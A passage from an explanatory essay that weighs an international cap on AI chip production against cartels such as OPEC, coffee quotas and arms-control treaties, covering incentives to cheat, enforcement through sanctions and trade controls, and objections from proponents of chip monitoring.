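A cartel's members restrict output because they earn more that way. A safety cap would mainly benefit everyone, including countries that had not joined, so governments would be tempted to free-ride. Chip makers might still profit from a cap. When memory was scarce in the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix kept almost 80 per cent of its revenue as operating profit, and Samsung's operating profit rose nearly ninefold. Buyers would pay higher prices under a cap. The largest buyers are the American technology companies that build AI data centres, and they would have at least as much reason to lobby against it as American computer makers had to oppose the memory price floors.

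The profit would depend on how strict the cap was. In the original four-producer example, the producers make 80 units in total without an agreement and earn 400 each. Any total between 20 and 80 units earns them more, because the higher price outweighs the lost sales. At 20 units the price is 100 and each earns 400 again, so a stricter cap would leave them worse off than no cap.

Even when a cap is profitable, producers may not have enough reason to obey it. Under a cap of 20 units in total, a producer that cheated could earn about 1,800 in the first period. If the others then abandoned the cap, each producer would earn 400, as much as under the cap. The cheat would lose nothing from their response, so no producer, however patient, would comply for the sake of profit.

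Retaliating by overproducing would also defeat the purpose of a chip cap, because the extra chips would cause the harm that countries had agreed to prevent. Saudi Arabia could flood the oil market to punish other OPEC members and then return to its quota, but countries enforcing a chip cap would need other penalties. The draft treaty relies on economic sanctions and, as a last resort, on action to disrupt a dangerous AI project. There would also be a presumption against selling AI chips or chip-making machines to countries outside the agreement, and even members would need the council's consent to buy the machines. These trade controls are one of the better reasons for optimism about a cap, because a fab depends on a few foreign suppliers, unlike an oil well or a coffee farm. However, China is already working to end that dependence.

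### Comparisons with OPEC and objections to a cap

The proposals mostly compare chip controls with arms control rather than with OPEC. Belfield uses a nuclear comparison, Al Ramiah and colleagues use a chemical one, and Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great powers scrapped dozens of warships. These treaties resemble a chip cap in purpose, since their members wanted security rather than a higher price. But warships had few private buyers, whereas chip makers sell a commercial product to customers who would pay for many more chips than they get now. The commodity agreements are a better guide to how that demand would put pressure on a cap.

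TSMC alone has a far larger share of its market than OPEC, which produced less than half of the world's oil even before it began cutting. Coffee is a closer match, because its quotas covered nearly all production and importers helped to enforce them. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would use market access in a similar way, by letting countries import advanced chips only if they regulated AI to an international standard.

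Some people who favour strict controls also object to a cap. Scher and colleagues would rather let chip production continue and monitor how the chips are used, because many uses are safe and valuable. They treat a cap as optional and a ban as the fallback. If monitoring works, the main effect of a cap is to lengthen the time a country would need to build superintelligence after leaving the treaty. If monitoring fails, a cap would still allow millions of new chips a year that nobody could supervise.

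Barnett and colleagues see timing as the main weakness of a moratorium, which works best if the chips needed for dangerous AI do not exist yet. In 2025 they cited forecasts that the supply of AI computing power would grow a hundredfold by 2030. A cap would likewise have less effect with every year of delay.

Other critics fear that governments would abuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that risk but think uncontrolled superintelligence could concentrate power even more. That reply would persuade only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon, and it does little to persuade a government that sees chips as a source of national strength. The Council on Foreign Relations' article argues for keeping American export controls because they preserve the American lead over China. A government with that aim would have little reason to accept a cap that applied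 to both countries.
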